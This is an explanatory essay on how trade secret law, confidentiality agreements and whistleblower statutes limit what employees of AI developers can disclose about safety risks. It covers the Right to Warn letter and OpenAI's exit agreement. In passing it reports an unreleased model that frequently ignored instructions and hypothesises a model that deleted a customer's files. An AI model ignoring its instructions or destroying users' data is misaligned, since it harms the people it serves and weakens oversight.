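# Trade secrets and safety disclosures by employees of AI developers

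## What AI developers keep secret and why employees may need to disclose it

The companies that build the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI, keep much of what they know about those models secret. They rely on trade secret law and employment contracts, which give them strong legal protection. A trade secret is, roughly, information that is commercially valuable because competitors lack it and that its owner takes care to keep secret. The owner can sue an employee who discloses it. Employment contracts usually go further and also forbid staff to disclose much information that has no commercial value to competitors.

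Some of the same information concerns the safety of people outside the company. An employee may know that a model due for release next month helps users plan cyberattacks, or that a thief could easily copy it. Outsiders often have no way to learn this, and an employee who tells them risks being sued, fired or both. Here, a *safety disclosure* means a report that an AI system, or a developer's handling of it, endangers people. The law protects only some safety disclosures, depending largely on whether the danger involves a violation of the law and who receives the report.

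### What developers hold in confidence

| Information | Use to a competitor | What it can show about danger |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights (the learned numbers that make up a trained model) | Very high: whoever copies them can run the model | Little in themselves |
| Architecture (the model's internal design) and training methods | High: they save years of failed experiments | Sometimes a good deal, if a method makes a model harder to control or monitor |
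| Sources of training data | Moderate to high | Illegal or deliberately poisoned material |
| Evaluation results | Moderate: they reveal how strong the next model is | Whether the model helps with weapons or cyberattacks, and whether its safeguards hold |
| Security practices | Low for an honest competitor, high for a thief | Whether someone could steal the weights |
| Incidents | Low | Failures that have already happened |
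| Release plans | High until the launch | Whether the company means to release before it has fixed a known problem |

Outsiders see little of this. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025), written at the request of California's governor, cites a 2024 index that scored 14 developers on what they publish. The average score was 47% for a model's risks, 31% for measures against those risks and 15% for the model's effects once people use it. It was also unclear from earlier research whether leading developers take certain precautions against theft of the weights, such as access controls and monitoring for insider threats. California and the European Union have since required developers to publish some information, so the scores are somewhat dated.

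Evaluation results and release plans are awkward because the same fact can matter to both a competitor and the public. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info*, OpenAI cancelled the release of a model in 2026 because it judged the model unreliable and found that it frequently ignored instructions. Before that became public, a competitor would have wanted to know about the gap in OpenAI's product line, and a regulator would have wanted the same information for different reasons. OpenAI treats its plans as valuable property. In November 2026, it accused Apple of learning about an unreleased device and its hardware roadmap through a former employee, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI countersues Apple for stealing trade secrets*.

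### The case for secrecy

There are good reasons to let developers keep secrets. *How to design AI whistleblower legislation*, a guide for lawmakers from the Institute for Law & AI, describes what could happen if a whistleblower law protected every disclosure about a frontier model. A company could obtain a competitor's weights and algorithms by hiring someone with access to them. Developers would then have less reason to spend money on research, since any breakthrough would soon be available to everyone.

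In August 2025, xAI sued Xuechen Li, an engineer who had accepted a job at OpenAI, alleging that he copied files that could save competitors billions of dollars and years of effort, according to The San Francisco Standard's *xAI sues former engineer, alleging he stole trade secrets* (2025). xAI wants damages, so it has an incentive to estimate the files' value highly. Attorneys told Schliep (2026), in *In AI Race, Trade Secret Suits Become Popular Safeguard*, that other kinds of intellectual property give AI technology rather weak protection, which makes trade secret law more important to developers.

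The public also has an interest in secrecy. Nobody can recall a model's weights once they are in circulation, and anyone who has them can train away the safeguards. A published account of how testers got a model to help design a pathogen might help someone else do the same. The Institute for Law & AI warns that legally protecting too much public disclosure could make it easier for criminals or foreign powers to replicate a hazardous capability.

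These arguments are strong for weights, architectures and training methods. They are much weaker for a statement like "the model failed our biological weapons test and the company intends to release it anyway". That statement doesn't show a competitor how to build a model, and it gives a terrorist little more than a hint about which model to try. The arguments are also stronger against publication than against a confidential report to an official who can keep the information secure.

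### The definition of a trade secret

The federal definition is in section 1839(3) of the U.S. Code's *Title 18—Crimes and Criminal Procedure*. Information is a trade secret if it meets all of these conditions:

- It is financial, business, scientific, technical, economic or engineering information, in any form.
- Its owner has taken reasonable measures to keep it secret.
- Others who could profit from it do not generally know it and could not easily find it out by proper means.
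- It has independent economic value, actual or potential, because of that secrecy.

Whether the information is of a type that can be a trade secret is rarely in dispute, since the statute's list covers everything in the table above. Under the Ninth Circuit's *Trade Secret—Defined*, a model jury instruction for federal courts in California and other western states, facts that an employee has memorized without keeping a copy can also be trade secrets if they meet the rest of the definition.

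It is usually easy for a frontier developer to show that it took reasonable measures to keep its information secret, because it restricts access, makes staff sign confidentiality agreements and monitors its network. A developer that left a file open to anyone would find this harder to show.

The secrecy condition matters more for safety disclosures. The statute treats reverse engineering and independent derivation as proper means of learning information, so a dangerous behavior that any customer can readily produce by typing questions into a released model is unlikely to be a trade secret. The same behavior in an unreleased model is much more likely to qualify, because nobody outside the developer can test the model.

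The main dispute is over economic value. Until 2016 the statute compared the owner's knowledge with that of "the public". Congress then replaced "the public" with a person who can obtain economic value from the information, which in practice usually means a competitor. Suppose an evaluation finds that a model will help with a cyberattack. Publishing that finding would hurt the developer's reputation and perhaps its sales, but that harm doesn't show that the finding has value to anyone else. The developer might answer that the result tells competitors how capable its model is, or which safeguard isn't worth trying. The statute covers "actual or potential" value, which gives that answer some support. The full report, with its methods and scores, fits the definition rather well, but the bare fact that the model failed a safety test seems to fit it badly. An employee deciding what to disclose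 can't be sure where between the two a court would draw the line.

### Misappropriation

A company that owns a trade secret has a claim only against someone who misappropriates it, either by acquiring it through improper means, such as theft or bribery, or by disclosing or using it without consent in breach of a duty. An employee who learned the secret legitimately through her work can still misappropriate it by passing it on, because she learned it in circumstances that obliged her to keep it secret. The definition, as worded, doesn't depend on motive, so an engineer who sends a training method to a newspaper out of concern for the public misappropriates it just as much as one who takes it to a new employer.

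The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 (DTSA) gives the owner of a trade secret a civil claim in federal court, in addition to any claim under state law. A judge can issue an injunction and award damages for the owner's loss and the other side's gain, or a reasonable royalty instead. If the misappropriation was willful and malicious, the judge can add up to twice that amount, plus attorney's fees. An employee's good motives might help show that it was not malicious. In extraordinary circumstances, a court can order property seized before the other side has had a hearing, to stop a secret from spreading.

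Criminal liability is narrower. To prove theft of trade secrets under chapter 90 of title 18 of the U.S. Code, prosecutors must show that the defendant meant to convert the secret to the economic benefit of someone other than the owner, and meant or knew that this would injure the owner. The offense carries up to ten years in prison. Economic espionage, in which the intended beneficiary is a foreign power (Congressional Research Service, *Stealing Trade Secrets and Economic Espionage*, 2016), carries up to 15 years and a fine of up to $5 million.

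Linwei Ding's case shows how much intent matters. Ding, a Google engineer, copied confidential files about the company's AI supercomputers to a personal account while he pursued business in China. A jury convicted him on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade secret theft, according to the Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* (2026) reports that the judge threw out the espionage convictions in August 2026 because prosecutors had not shown that Ding knew his actions would benefit the Chinese government, and in September sentenced him to a day short of 12 months for the thefts. Ding is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. By contrast, an employee who takes an evaluation report to a safety regulator seeks no economic benefit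 for anyone. The theft offense requires intent to benefit someone economically, so it doesn't fit her case, and her exposure under trade secret law is mostly civil.

### Duties from contract and from other laws

A disclosure that reveals no trade secret can still breach a confidentiality agreement. The agreement defines what information is confidential, so a company suing under it may not have to prove that the information had any economic value.

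Whatever the contract says, an employee who breaks into a restricted system to find evidence may violate the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal statute on unauthorized access to computers. The DTSA's immunity for certain confidential disclosures does not excuse unlawful access to the material.

Export rules matter when the recipient is foreign or abroad. According to GAO's *B-337935*, a decision of Congress's audit office, the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 requires a license to export the weights of the most advanced models. The Commerce Department said in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, but lawyers at Pillsbury, writing after the GAO decision, considered it still legally in effect. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) reports that a June 2026 Commerce letter treated remote access alone to certain models as a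 controlled release, breaking with the department's advisory opinions going back to 2009. An employee who gave a colleague abroad a login to demonstrate a dangerous model could therefore face an export-control problem separate from any trade secret issue. A plain-language description of the danger carries much less of this risk than the weights or a working login.

### Being sued and being fired

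An employee who discloses information may be held liable for revealing it, and her employer may also punish her at work. An *immunity* protects her only from liability, while *retaliation protection* covers only punishment by her employer.

An employee can be immune from trade secret liability but still unprotected from retaliation. For example, an engineer in a state with weak whistleblower law might suspect that her company's claims about a model violate a consumer protection statute. If she describes the company's secret test methods to a state official, in confidence and solely to report the suspected violation, the Defend Trade Secrets Act (DTSA) gives her immunity from liability under trade secret law. That immunity doesn't stop the company from firing her. The Institute for Law & AI notes that no federal statute protects private-sector whistleblowers from retaliation by default, though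 particular industries have their own laws.

Illinois's whistleblower statute, by contrast, protects an employee who believes in good faith that the employer's activity poses a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, even if the activity is legal. Suppose an engineer there tells an agency that a lawful training method makes a model dangerous, and explains how the method works. The company cannot legally fire him for the report. But the DTSA immunity requires a suspected violation of law, and he suspects none, so the company might still sue him for disclosing the method. He could argue that the suit is itself retaliation, and a court might agree.

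### Who might receive a disclosure

A manager or the board can fix a safety problem fastest, and telling them keeps the information inside the company, but they may be the people who decided to ignore it. The employee's own lawyer can advise on what the law permits and can report to the authorities on the employee's behalf. A government official can sometimes compel the company to act. The immunity in the Defend Trade Secrets Act (DTSA) covers only disclosures to attorneys, to government officials and in court filings.

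An outside researcher may understand technical evidence of a danger better than other recipients, and a journalist can reach the public when every other recipient has done nothing. Both are riskier choices for the employee. The researcher or journalist may also face claims, since the statute's definition of misappropriation covers a person who discloses a secret knowing that it came from someone with a duty to keep it. In *Protecting AI Whistleblowers*, Bullock and Arnold (2025) support the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bipartisan bill in Congress, but point out that it would protect reports of danger made to the government or within the company, and not those made to the media or watchdog groups. Employees can lose their jobs over the choice of recipient. In October 2026 OpenAI fired three safety researchers over their handling of sensitive information, partly in work with an outside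 evaluator, though it denies firing them for raising safety concerns, according to ETV Bharat's *Parted Ways For 'Breach Of Trust'* (2026).

### The "Right to Warn" letter

The conflict became widely known in 2024. In May, news broke that OpenAI had pressed departing employees to sign sweeping nondisclosure and nondisparagement agreements or lose equity they had already earned. On June 4, thirteen current and former employees of AI companies published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar et al., 2024). According to Sherry's *Why OpenAI Employees Are Calling for Whistleblower Protections*, eleven of them were current or former employees of OpenAI and two of Google DeepMind. The four still at OpenAI signed anonymously. The computer scientists Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter.

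The signatories argued that ordinary whistleblower protection was not enough because it "focus[es] on illegal activity" while many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated. They were largely right. Bommasani and colleagues, citing a survey of whistleblower laws in several jurisdictions, also found that many focus on violations of law, and noted that a company could release a model against its own safety policy without breaking any law. There were exceptions, such as the federal law that protects railroad workers who report hazardous conditions. California added another in 2025 with SB 53, which covers some employees of frontier developers.

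The letter put four requests to the companies:

1. They should neither make nor enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risks, and should not punish such criticism by withholding vested economic benefits.
2. They should set up a verifiably anonymous way for employees to raise concerns with the board, with regulators and with an independent expert organization.
3. They should let employees raise concerns with those bodies and with the public, so long as trade secrets and other intellectual property are "appropriately protected".
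4. They should not retaliate against employees who publicly share confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

The signatories conceded that employees should avoid releasing confidential information unnecessarily and should first use an adequate anonymous process where one exists. They claimed the freedom to publish confidential information as a last resort, but not trade secrets. The letter does not address what an employee should do when she cannot describe a danger without revealing a trade secret.

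## How far confidentiality agreements reach beyond trade secrets

A confidentiality agreement can cover facts that are merely embarrassing, facts that no competitor could use, and its own existence. The best-known example among AI developers is the OpenAI exit agreement that led to the Right to Warn letter.

### OpenAI's exit agreement

OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign such agreements since at least 2017, according to *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a post on the forum LessWrong that the researcher Adam Scholl co-wrote. Its main terms were:

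- Former employees had to keep the agreement's terms "completely confidential", "now and forever".
- They could not make disparaging or derogatory statements about OpenAI to any third party in a manner "reasonably calculated to harm OpenAI's reputation".
- Anyone who broke these promises was liable for "all damages OpenAI might incur", with no upper limit.

The ban on disparagement applied whether or not a statement revealed a secret. Kelsey Piper, the Vox journalist who broke the story, wrote that a former employee might violate it by telling a friend that OpenAI's latest public research paper was poor, according to Whistleblower Network News. One former employee who had signed pointed out, in a comment on the LessWrong post, that ordinary confidentiality agreements already prevented criticism based on inside information. The ban on disparagement therefore mattered only for criticism based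 on public information, and the two promises together left former employees very little basis for criticizing OpenAI.

OpenAI used employees' equity, a large part of their pay, to pressure them to sign. Employees with vested units had to sign a release within 60 days "in order to retain such Units", according to a separation letter that Vox obtained and that Hasnain quotes on a personal website. Chambord Benton-Hayes, a California employment lawyer, told Vox that threatening to take back vested equity was "egregious and unusual", Business Insider reports.

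Daniel Kokotajlo, who had spent two years on OpenAI's governance and safety teams, left in April 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticize the company. He expected to lose equity worth about 85% of his family's net worth, according to *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo*, a case study by AIWI, an organization that supports AI whistleblowers. News outlets valued the equity at $1.7 million to $2 million. Refusing did not give him the right to disclose what he knew, because he said he still had confidentiality obligations from an agreement he signed when he joined.

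The day after Vox published its report on May 17, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that the company would not cancel anyone's vested equity. He also claimed not to have known about the provision, but Vox then published documents he had signed in April 2023 for the company that handles OpenAI's equity. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, acknowledged that the provision dated from 2019. OpenAI said it had never canceled vested equity. It removed the ban on disparagement from its standard exit agreement and promised to release former employees from the ban unless it was mutual. Anthropic removed similar terms from its standard severance agreements that summer.

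These changes were voluntary, and the affair did not itself change the law, although employees complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission in July 2024 and California's SB 53 has since limited what some developers can put in a contract. The affair also did not change the agreements that employees sign when they join, which cover most of what an employee would need to disclose about a danger.

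### What a confidentiality clause contains

Apple's standard agreement is a useful example because Apple has quoted it at length in two recent lawsuits. In Apple (2025), Apple sued Di Liu, an engineer who had worked on its Vision Pro headset and left for Snap. In Apple (2026), it sued two other former employees and OpenAI.

Confidentiality agreements reach beyond trade secrets mainly because they define confidential information broadly. Apple's employees promise to protect "Proprietary Information", which includes trade secrets but also reports, ideas and "any other materials or information relating to past, existing, and future products and services". Suppose an AI developer used the same words, and an engineer there knew that the company had skipped its second round of safety tests to meet a launch date. A competitor could not use that fact, so it is probably not a trade secret, but the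 definition would cover it because it is information relating to a product. The definition would also cover the fact that a manager overruled the safety team, or that a model deleted a customer's files last year and the company kept quiet about it.

Exclusions narrow the definition of confidential information, most commonly by removing what is already public or what the employee knew before she joined. Agreements can also exclude disclosures that the law requires and the general skills people pick up in any job. Without an exclusion for public information, an employee could in principle breach her agreement by repeating something from a newspaper. The passages that Apple quotes contain no exclusions, but the full agreement may, since Apple, as the plaintiff, has little reason to quote them.

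The duration of a confidentiality agreement matters in AI development because models become obsolete within a year or two. Apple's employees may not use or disclose Proprietary Information "during or after employment" without written consent, and the obligation has no end date. Under the same clause, an engineer at an AI developer would still be barred from disclosing a dangerous flaw in a model that the company retired years ago.

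Most agreements also require employees to return materials when they leave. Under Apple's agreement, a departing employee may not take any document or copy that contains Proprietary Information. She breaches the agreement by keeping such a file at home, even if she never shows it to anyone.

Apple's suit against Liu best illustrates the remedies. Apple alleged that he had copied thousands of files to his personal cloud storage, but sued him only for breach of contract. Although it said the files were economically valuable, the contract claim did not require it to prove that any particular file was a trade secret. Apple asked for damages, legal fees and an order letting a forensic examiner of its choosing inspect Liu's devices and cloud accounts. Liu settled, returned the information and paid Apple damages. Such an inspection would especially worry a whistleblower, since it could show the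 company which journalists or officials she had contacted.

| | Trade secret law | A broad confidentiality agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Economic value | Necessary | Unnecessary |
| Public information | Outside the law's protection | Inside the agreement, unless an exclusion removes it |
| Precautions by the owner | Necessary | The employee's promise may be enough |
| Duration | Until the information becomes generally known | Often unlimited |
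| Forbidden conduct | Improper acquisition, use or disclosure | Any unauthorized use or disclosure, and often keeping copies |
| Remedies | Injunction and damages, with extra damages for willful and malicious conduct | Injunction and damages, plus agreed terms such as legal fees or the loss of a bonus |

The gap between the two columns is sometimes smaller in practice because companies also claim a great deal as trade secrets. In the 2026 complaint, Apple's list of trade secrets includes failure analyses and knowledge of which approaches its engineers tried and rejected. An AI developer could similarly claim a failed safety test as a trade secret, though it wouldn't need to if it had a broad confidentiality agreement.

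### How common broad clauses are

The best evidence comes from *Beyond Trade Secrecy* (2024), for which law professors Hrdy and Seaman collected confidentiality agreements between employers and workers that had come to light in federal trade secret lawsuits. They found 446 agreements in suits from May 2016 to May 2017 and coded the terms of each, according to ProMarket's summary, *Confidentiality Agreements Can Act Like Noncompetes* (2024).

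The vast majority of the agreements used a broader term than "trade secret", such as "confidential" or "proprietary". About 40% did not expressly exclude information that was public or generally known in the industry. Most provided for an injunction if the employee broke the agreement, and nearly half provided for attorney's fees and costs. Almost none had a time limit. On this evidence, Apple's clause is fairly ordinary.

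Every agreement in the study came from a trade secret suit, so the numbers shouldn't be generalized to all American workplaces or to AI developers. A company that sues its former staff may also write more aggressive contracts. The study is much better evidence that broad clauses are common among companies that go to court, which are the ones an employee has most reason to worry about. The agreements are also all at least nine years old, and even if a clause lacks an exclusion, a judge might refuse to enforce it against someone who repeated public information. Hrdy and Seaman cite a separate survey of over 33,000 people, which estimated that confidentiality agreements of any breadth cover about 57% of American workers.

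Hrdy and Seaman want courts to presume that a confidentiality agreement is unenforceable where it goes beyond trade secrets. The employer would then have to prove that the agreement was reasonably related to protecting legitimately secret information. A law review note, *Loosening the Confidentiality Straitjacket* (2026), argues that narrower enforcement would not endanger the most valuable proprietary information, because other areas of law largely protect it.

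That seems right for model weights and training methods, which are plainly trade secrets, but less clearly right for a developer's security practices. A description of a weakness in the system that guards the weights may not qualify as a trade secret, but the developer has a good reason to keep it from thieves. Hrdy and Seaman's proposal could accommodate this, since the developer could justify a clause about security weaknesses, though it would have more trouble justifying one about everything relating to its products.

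### When courts refuse to enforce a clause

California has the strongest rule against overbroad clauses, and most of the leading American developers are based there. Section 16600 of its Business and Professions Code voids a contract to the extent that it restrains anyone from engaging in a lawful profession, trade or business. Legislators aimed it at noncompetes, which bar former employees from working for a rival, but in *Brown v. TGS Management* (2020) a California appeals court applied it to a confidentiality agreement.

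Richard Brown worked for TGS for more than ten years in statistical arbitrage, a form of computerized securities trading. His agreement defined confidential information to include anything "used or usable in" trading securities or related to it. One exclusion covered generally known information, but the methods of statistical arbitrage aren't generally known. Another covered what Brown had known before he joined, but only if he had written records to prove it. According to the employment law firm Littler, the court thought this absurd. The court held that the provisions "operate as a de facto noncompete provision" because they kept Brown out of his field for life.

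The case is more interesting for whistleblowers because the breach TGS alleged was a court filing. TGS did not accuse Brown of taking its methods to a competitor. According to Justia's *Brown v. TGS Management Co., LLC*, TGS dismissed him in 2016 and offered him a draft separation agreement. He rejected it, went to court for a ruling that he was free to compete, and then filed a copy of the draft, which revealed TGS's clients and its bonus formula. TGS answered that he had forfeited two bonuses by filing it. An arbitrator agreed, and a lower court confirmed the award. The appeals court reversed because the arbitrator had enforced provisions that illegally restricted Brown's right to work.

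A rule about the freedom to work thus helped a man whose offense was disclosing information. An AI engineer who told a journalist about a skipped safety test could try the same defense. She would argue that her agreement covers so much that she could never work in AI again without breaching it, so it is void and the company can't punish her under it.

This defense has several weaknesses. Section 16600 protects work, not speech as such. It would help the engineer little against a clause that forbade only the disclosure of safety test results, because such a clause would not stop anyone from taking a job at a rival. She would have a stronger defense against a broader clause, but a court might strike out only the part that restrains her work, since the statute makes a contract void only "to that extent". TGS also did not defend the breadth of its definition, according to the National Law Review,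 and argued instead about the arbitrator's powers. A better-prepared employer would fight on both points. Even if the engineer defeated the contract, she would still face any trade secret claim.

Later decisions have differed. In January 2022 a San Francisco trial court found Google's confidentiality agreement unenforceable because it did not ensure that employees could use or share their skills with prospective employers. Hrdy, writing on the blog Written Description (2023), welcomes the general trend but calls the Google opinion "quite extreme" even compared with the others she and Seaman reviewed. In April 2025 a federal court in California upheld a ban on using or disclosing confidential information in *Olson v. World Financial Group*. The court considered the ban broad but "not so broad [as] to be void under section 16600". Littler reads the cases since *Brown* as generally allowing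 broad provisions that do not prohibit competition.

*Olson* is probably the better guide to how a court would treat an ordinary clause. Under that approach, a developer can forbid disclosure of much that isn't a trade secret, as long as its staff can still work elsewhere. Employees outside California usually start from a worse position, since Hrdy and Seaman found that courts tend to enforce confidentiality agreements by default, although a growing number have refused when the agreement worked like a noncompete. A court may also refuse to enforce a contract on public policy grounds, a separate defense that fits a whistleblower's case more naturally.

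### Apple's agreement in court

A court may soon test Apple's agreement too. On November 27, 2026, OpenAI filed counterclaims in the suit Apple brought in July. OpenAI argued that Apple defines confidential information so broadly that former employees might be unable to use their professional skills and knowledge, according to Mint's *OpenAI vs Apple*. It also challenged a term that stops former employees from recruiting their old colleagues for a year. Larson's *OpenAI accuses Apple of trade secret theft, unfair hiring restrictions* quotes OpenAI's complaint about Apple's "expansive employment restraints".

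Apple calls the counterclaims an attempt to distract from its own case, which it says is about the deliberate theft of secrets. This is a fair reply to the accusation as a whole, since an overbroad contract would not excuse stealing a trade secret, but it doesn't answer the argument about the contract. The chip startup Rivos made a similar argument against the same agreement in 2023, when it accused Apple of illegally restricting employees' mobility, according to Fortune (2023). JURIST's *Apple challenges OpenAI’s hardware push in trade-secret lawsuit* (2026) notes that Apple and Rivos settled in 2024.

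*Apple vs OpenAI* (2026), a news explainer, reports that as of late November 2026 neither side had proven its allegations of trade secret theft, and the trial was due to start on July 19, 2027. OpenAI had agreed in October not to use the disputed Apple information in the meantime. If the court rules on the agreement, the result will matter beyond Apple. OpenAI, which wants to hire Apple's engineers, is arguing that a broad definition of confidential information is unlawful. Its own employees could use that argument against it if their agreements contain similar wording.

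### Why an unenforceable clause still deters

An employee considering a disclosure has to decide before any court has ruled on her agreement. Even if her lawyer tells her that the clause is probably void, she has to consider what happens if the lawyer is wrong and what it would cost to litigate the question.

Brown went to court in October 2016 and won his appeal four years later, after losing in arbitration and in a lower court. Even then, the appeals court sent the case back for further proceedings. Few employees can afford years of litigation as easily as a developer can. If the agreement also makes a losing employee pay the company's legal fees, the bill could be ruinous.

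Equity and deferred bonuses make this worse because they shift the burden of going to court onto the employee. A company normally has to sue a former employee to get damages, but if it controls her shares or owes her a bonus, it can keep them, as TGS did, and wait for her to sue. Suppose she has $2 million in vested equity, and her lawyer sees a 10% chance that the company could lawfully cancel it. Her expected loss from speaking is $200,000 before legal fees, and she has nothing to gain personally. Many people would sensibly stay quiet at those odds, even though the threat would probably fail.

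Concern for reputation can also deter people from breaking a confidentiality agreement. The former OpenAI employee who commented on the LessWrong post had since received legal advice that the whole exit agreement was unlikely to be enforceable, and said that fear of financial penalties had never affected their decisions. Signing probably had some effect anyway, because the commenter had gone on to work with METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, and wanted a reputation for keeping agreements so that developers would continue to share confidential information. An outside evaluator who needs access to unreleased models has a reason to keep even unenforceable agreements.

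A developer could remove much of the uncertainty by stating publicly that its agreements don't prevent employees from raising safety concerns. AIWI reports that the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, gave only Anthropic full marks for such a statement in January 2026. OpenAI and Google each got 7 out of 10. Meta and xAI got zero because they had disclosed no such protection.

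Vague releases leave former employees with some uncertainty about their obligations. The METR commenter noted that OpenAI had sent its release by email, although the original agreement allowed changes only in a document signed by both parties. Another former employee, released from the ban on disparagement, wanted to say so publicly but realized that the promise to keep the agreement secret might still apply. This person said nothing at first and wrote to OpenAI's human resources department for permission to mention that the agreement had existed.

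## What former researchers may say from general skill and knowledge

A researcher who leaves an AI developer remembers what she learned there, such as which kinds of training run tend to fail and how quickly the models have been improving. Some of this is *general skill and knowledge*, which she may use or speak about after leaving, and the rest belongs to the employer. Courts in all fifty states agree that an employer can't claim an employee's general knowledge, skill and experience as a trade secret (Hrdy, *The General Knowledge, Skill, and Experience Paradox*, 2019). Hrdy calls this a paradox because the law also lets employers share their secrets with staff, who inevitably learn from them.

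### The American test

Courts often start from section 42, comment d, of the American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Unfair Competition* (1995). The institute is a body of judges, lawyers and professors, and its restatements summarize case law without binding anyone. Under comment d, general skill stays with the employee even if the employer paid for the training that produced it. The comment gives courts several considerations for deciding whether a piece of information is general skill:

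- Specialized information unique to the employer's business is more likely to be a secret than information that is widely known in the industry.
- The employer's claim is stronger if it contributed more to the information than the employee did, or if competitors have tried and failed to develop it.
- An employee who takes a physical copy invites the inference that the information goes beyond her own skill.
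- Courts ordinarily won't protect information so closely integrated with her overall work experience that she couldn't otherwise get a job suited to her qualifications.

A researcher's general sense of why large training runs become unstable fits the last item well, while the exact settings her employer found after a hundred failed runs fit the first much better.

The employer has to define the trade secret it claims. Under section 39 of the Restatement, a court may require a more specific definition when the claimed secret is closely integrated with general skill. An agreement that labels something a trade secret is evidence that it is one, but the employee can ordinarily still dispute the label.

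### The English test

The leading English case is *Faccenda Chicken v Fowler*, which the Court of Appeal decided in 1986. Fowler was the sales manager of a company that sold fresh chickens from refrigerated vans. He left and set up a rival business in the same area, and several colleagues joined him. Faccenda sued over their use of its customers' names, delivery routes and prices. The trial judge divided an employee's information into three classes:

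1. Information that is trivial or easy to find in public sources. The employee may disclose it even while she still has the job.
2. Information that she must treat as confidential during her employment, but that necessarily stays in her head and becomes part of her own skill. After leaving, she may use it in competition with her old employer.
3. Specific trade secrets, which she may not use for anyone else's benefit even after leaving, and even if she knows them by heart.

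The trial judge put the sales information in the second class, so Fowler won, and the Court of Appeal agreed with the result. The court told judges to consider the nature of the job and of the information, whether the employer had stressed that the information was confidential, and whether the information is easy to separate from what the employee is free to use.

The English rule may be less generous than the American one to someone who wants to warn the public. In the United States, general skill isn't a trade secret, so the former employer has no trade secret claim whether the researcher uses it at work or publishes it. In England, the freedom to use information in the second class protects a former employee's ability to earn a living. The Court of Appeal left open whether an employer deserves more protection against a former employee who merely sells confidential information to a third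 party. A researcher who gives information to a newspaper for free is neither selling it nor earning a living from her skills. Former employees of Google DeepMind in London therefore have less certainty about what they may say than former colleagues in California.

### Remembering instead of copying

Most courts now treat trade secrets that a former employee remembers the same as those taken on paper, as does the Ninth Circuit's model jury instruction. Some employees assume that whatever they can remember is theirs, and an older case supports them. In 1911 a New York court declared that it could not make a man who changes employers "wipe clean the slate of his memory". *Can't Get It out of My Head* (Murphy 2023) cites decisions rejecting the distinction between memory and paper from the supreme courts of Arkansas, Ohio and Washington. In the Washington case, two former insurance employees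 had done essentially the same thing, but the trial court made them pay very different damages because one claimed to have remembered his top 50 customers. The supreme court thought this unfair.

The modern rule is sensible, because otherwise an engineer could study a training method the night before she resigned and then recite it to a rival. Murphy objects that courts treat innocent recall the same way. The federal and uniform state statutes generally require that a person know, or have reason to know, that the information came from a breach of duty or other improper means. Murphy argues that someone who no longer remembers where she learned a fact, or honestly believes she thought of it herself, often lacks that knowledge. Courts apply the requirement inconsistently, and some ignore it.

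This problem is likely to affect anyone who writes about AI after leaving a developer. Two years later, a former researcher may not know whether she first met an idea in a published paper or an internal meeting. Murphy's argument would help her, but it is a proposal that courts have not generally adopted. She would be safer if she could find the idea in a public source before publishing.

### Inevitable disclosure

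Some courts have restrained former employees who had neither copied nor disclosed anything. *Trade Secrets* (Contigiani, Hsu and Barankay, 2018) describes the doctrine of *inevitable disclosure*, which lets an employer limit a worker's movement to a rival if she would "inevitably disclose" the employer's secrets there.

The best-known case is *PepsiCo v. Redmond* (1995). William Redmond managed Pepsi's business in California and knew its plans for pricing and distributing sports drinks. He accepted a job at Quaker Oats, which sold Gatorade. A federal appeals court upheld an order that kept him out of the job for several months, reasoning that he could hardly make decisions about Gatorade without relying on what he knew of Pepsi's plans.

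A California appeals court rejected the inevitable disclosure doctrine in *Whyte v. Schlage Lock* (2002), which concerned a sales executive who moved from one lock manufacturer to another. The court reasoned that the doctrine gave the employer an after-the-fact noncompete agreement that the employee had never accepted. A California court went further in *Hooked Media Group v. Apple* (2020), holding that a company can't bring a trade secret claim merely because a former employee relies on what she knows in her next job, according to *The New York Times Features Sarah Tishler's Analysis of Legal Gray Areas* (2026), a collection of posts by the law firm Beck Reed Riden. Under the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act, a judge can't use an injunction to stop a person from taking a job, and any conditions on the job must rest on evidence of threatened misappropriation, "not merely on the information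 the person knows".

These cases are about jobs, but they also matter to researchers who intend to speak. If knowing secrets were enough for an injunction, a developer could try to keep a former safety researcher from joining an outside evaluator or a policy institute by arguing that she would draw on its secrets in everything she wrote. In California, the developer would need evidence that she had disclosed a secret or threatened to.

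### Expertise and secrets in machine learning

Trade secrets are especially hard to distinguish from general knowledge for sophisticated employees in highly technical jobs, according to *Distinguishing Between an Employee's General Knowledge and Trade Secrets* (1994). Machine learning researchers are an extreme case because much of their expertise is knowing what has and hasn't worked.

Suppose a team spends four months trying to train a model to report its own mistakes, and fails. Everyone on the team is a better researcher for it, but the failure may also be a trade secret, because a competitor who learns of it can avoid four months of work. Lawyers call this kind of knowledge negative information. The Restatement rejects the old requirement that a business must be using a secret, partly because that requirement left it unclear whether negative information was protected. Taken literally,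 protecting negative information would oblige a researcher in a new job to repeat a mistake she already knows about. IPWatchdog's *How to Change Jobs and Embrace Inefficiency* (2018) more or less accepts this and advises people to base new work on general knowledge and be willing to start over. This advice is unattractive if the failed experiment tested a safety technique that another company is about to rely on.

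A scaling result measures how much a model improves as its developer adds computing power or data. Researchers have published many such results, and the general pattern is common knowledge. A developer's unpublished curve for its newest method could be worth a great deal, because the company can use it to decide whether to spend a billion dollars on a larger training run. A researcher who has seen fifty of these curves will have an expert opinion about whether progress is slowing, but she will have formed it from secrets.

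A research direction can go from secret to general knowledge in about a year. If an OpenAI researcher had told outsiders in early 2024 that the company was using large-scale reinforcement learning to make models reason at length before answering, they would have revealed something valuable. That September, OpenAI announced o1, a model that worked this way, and by early 2025 a Chinese competitor had published a detailed method for building a similar one.

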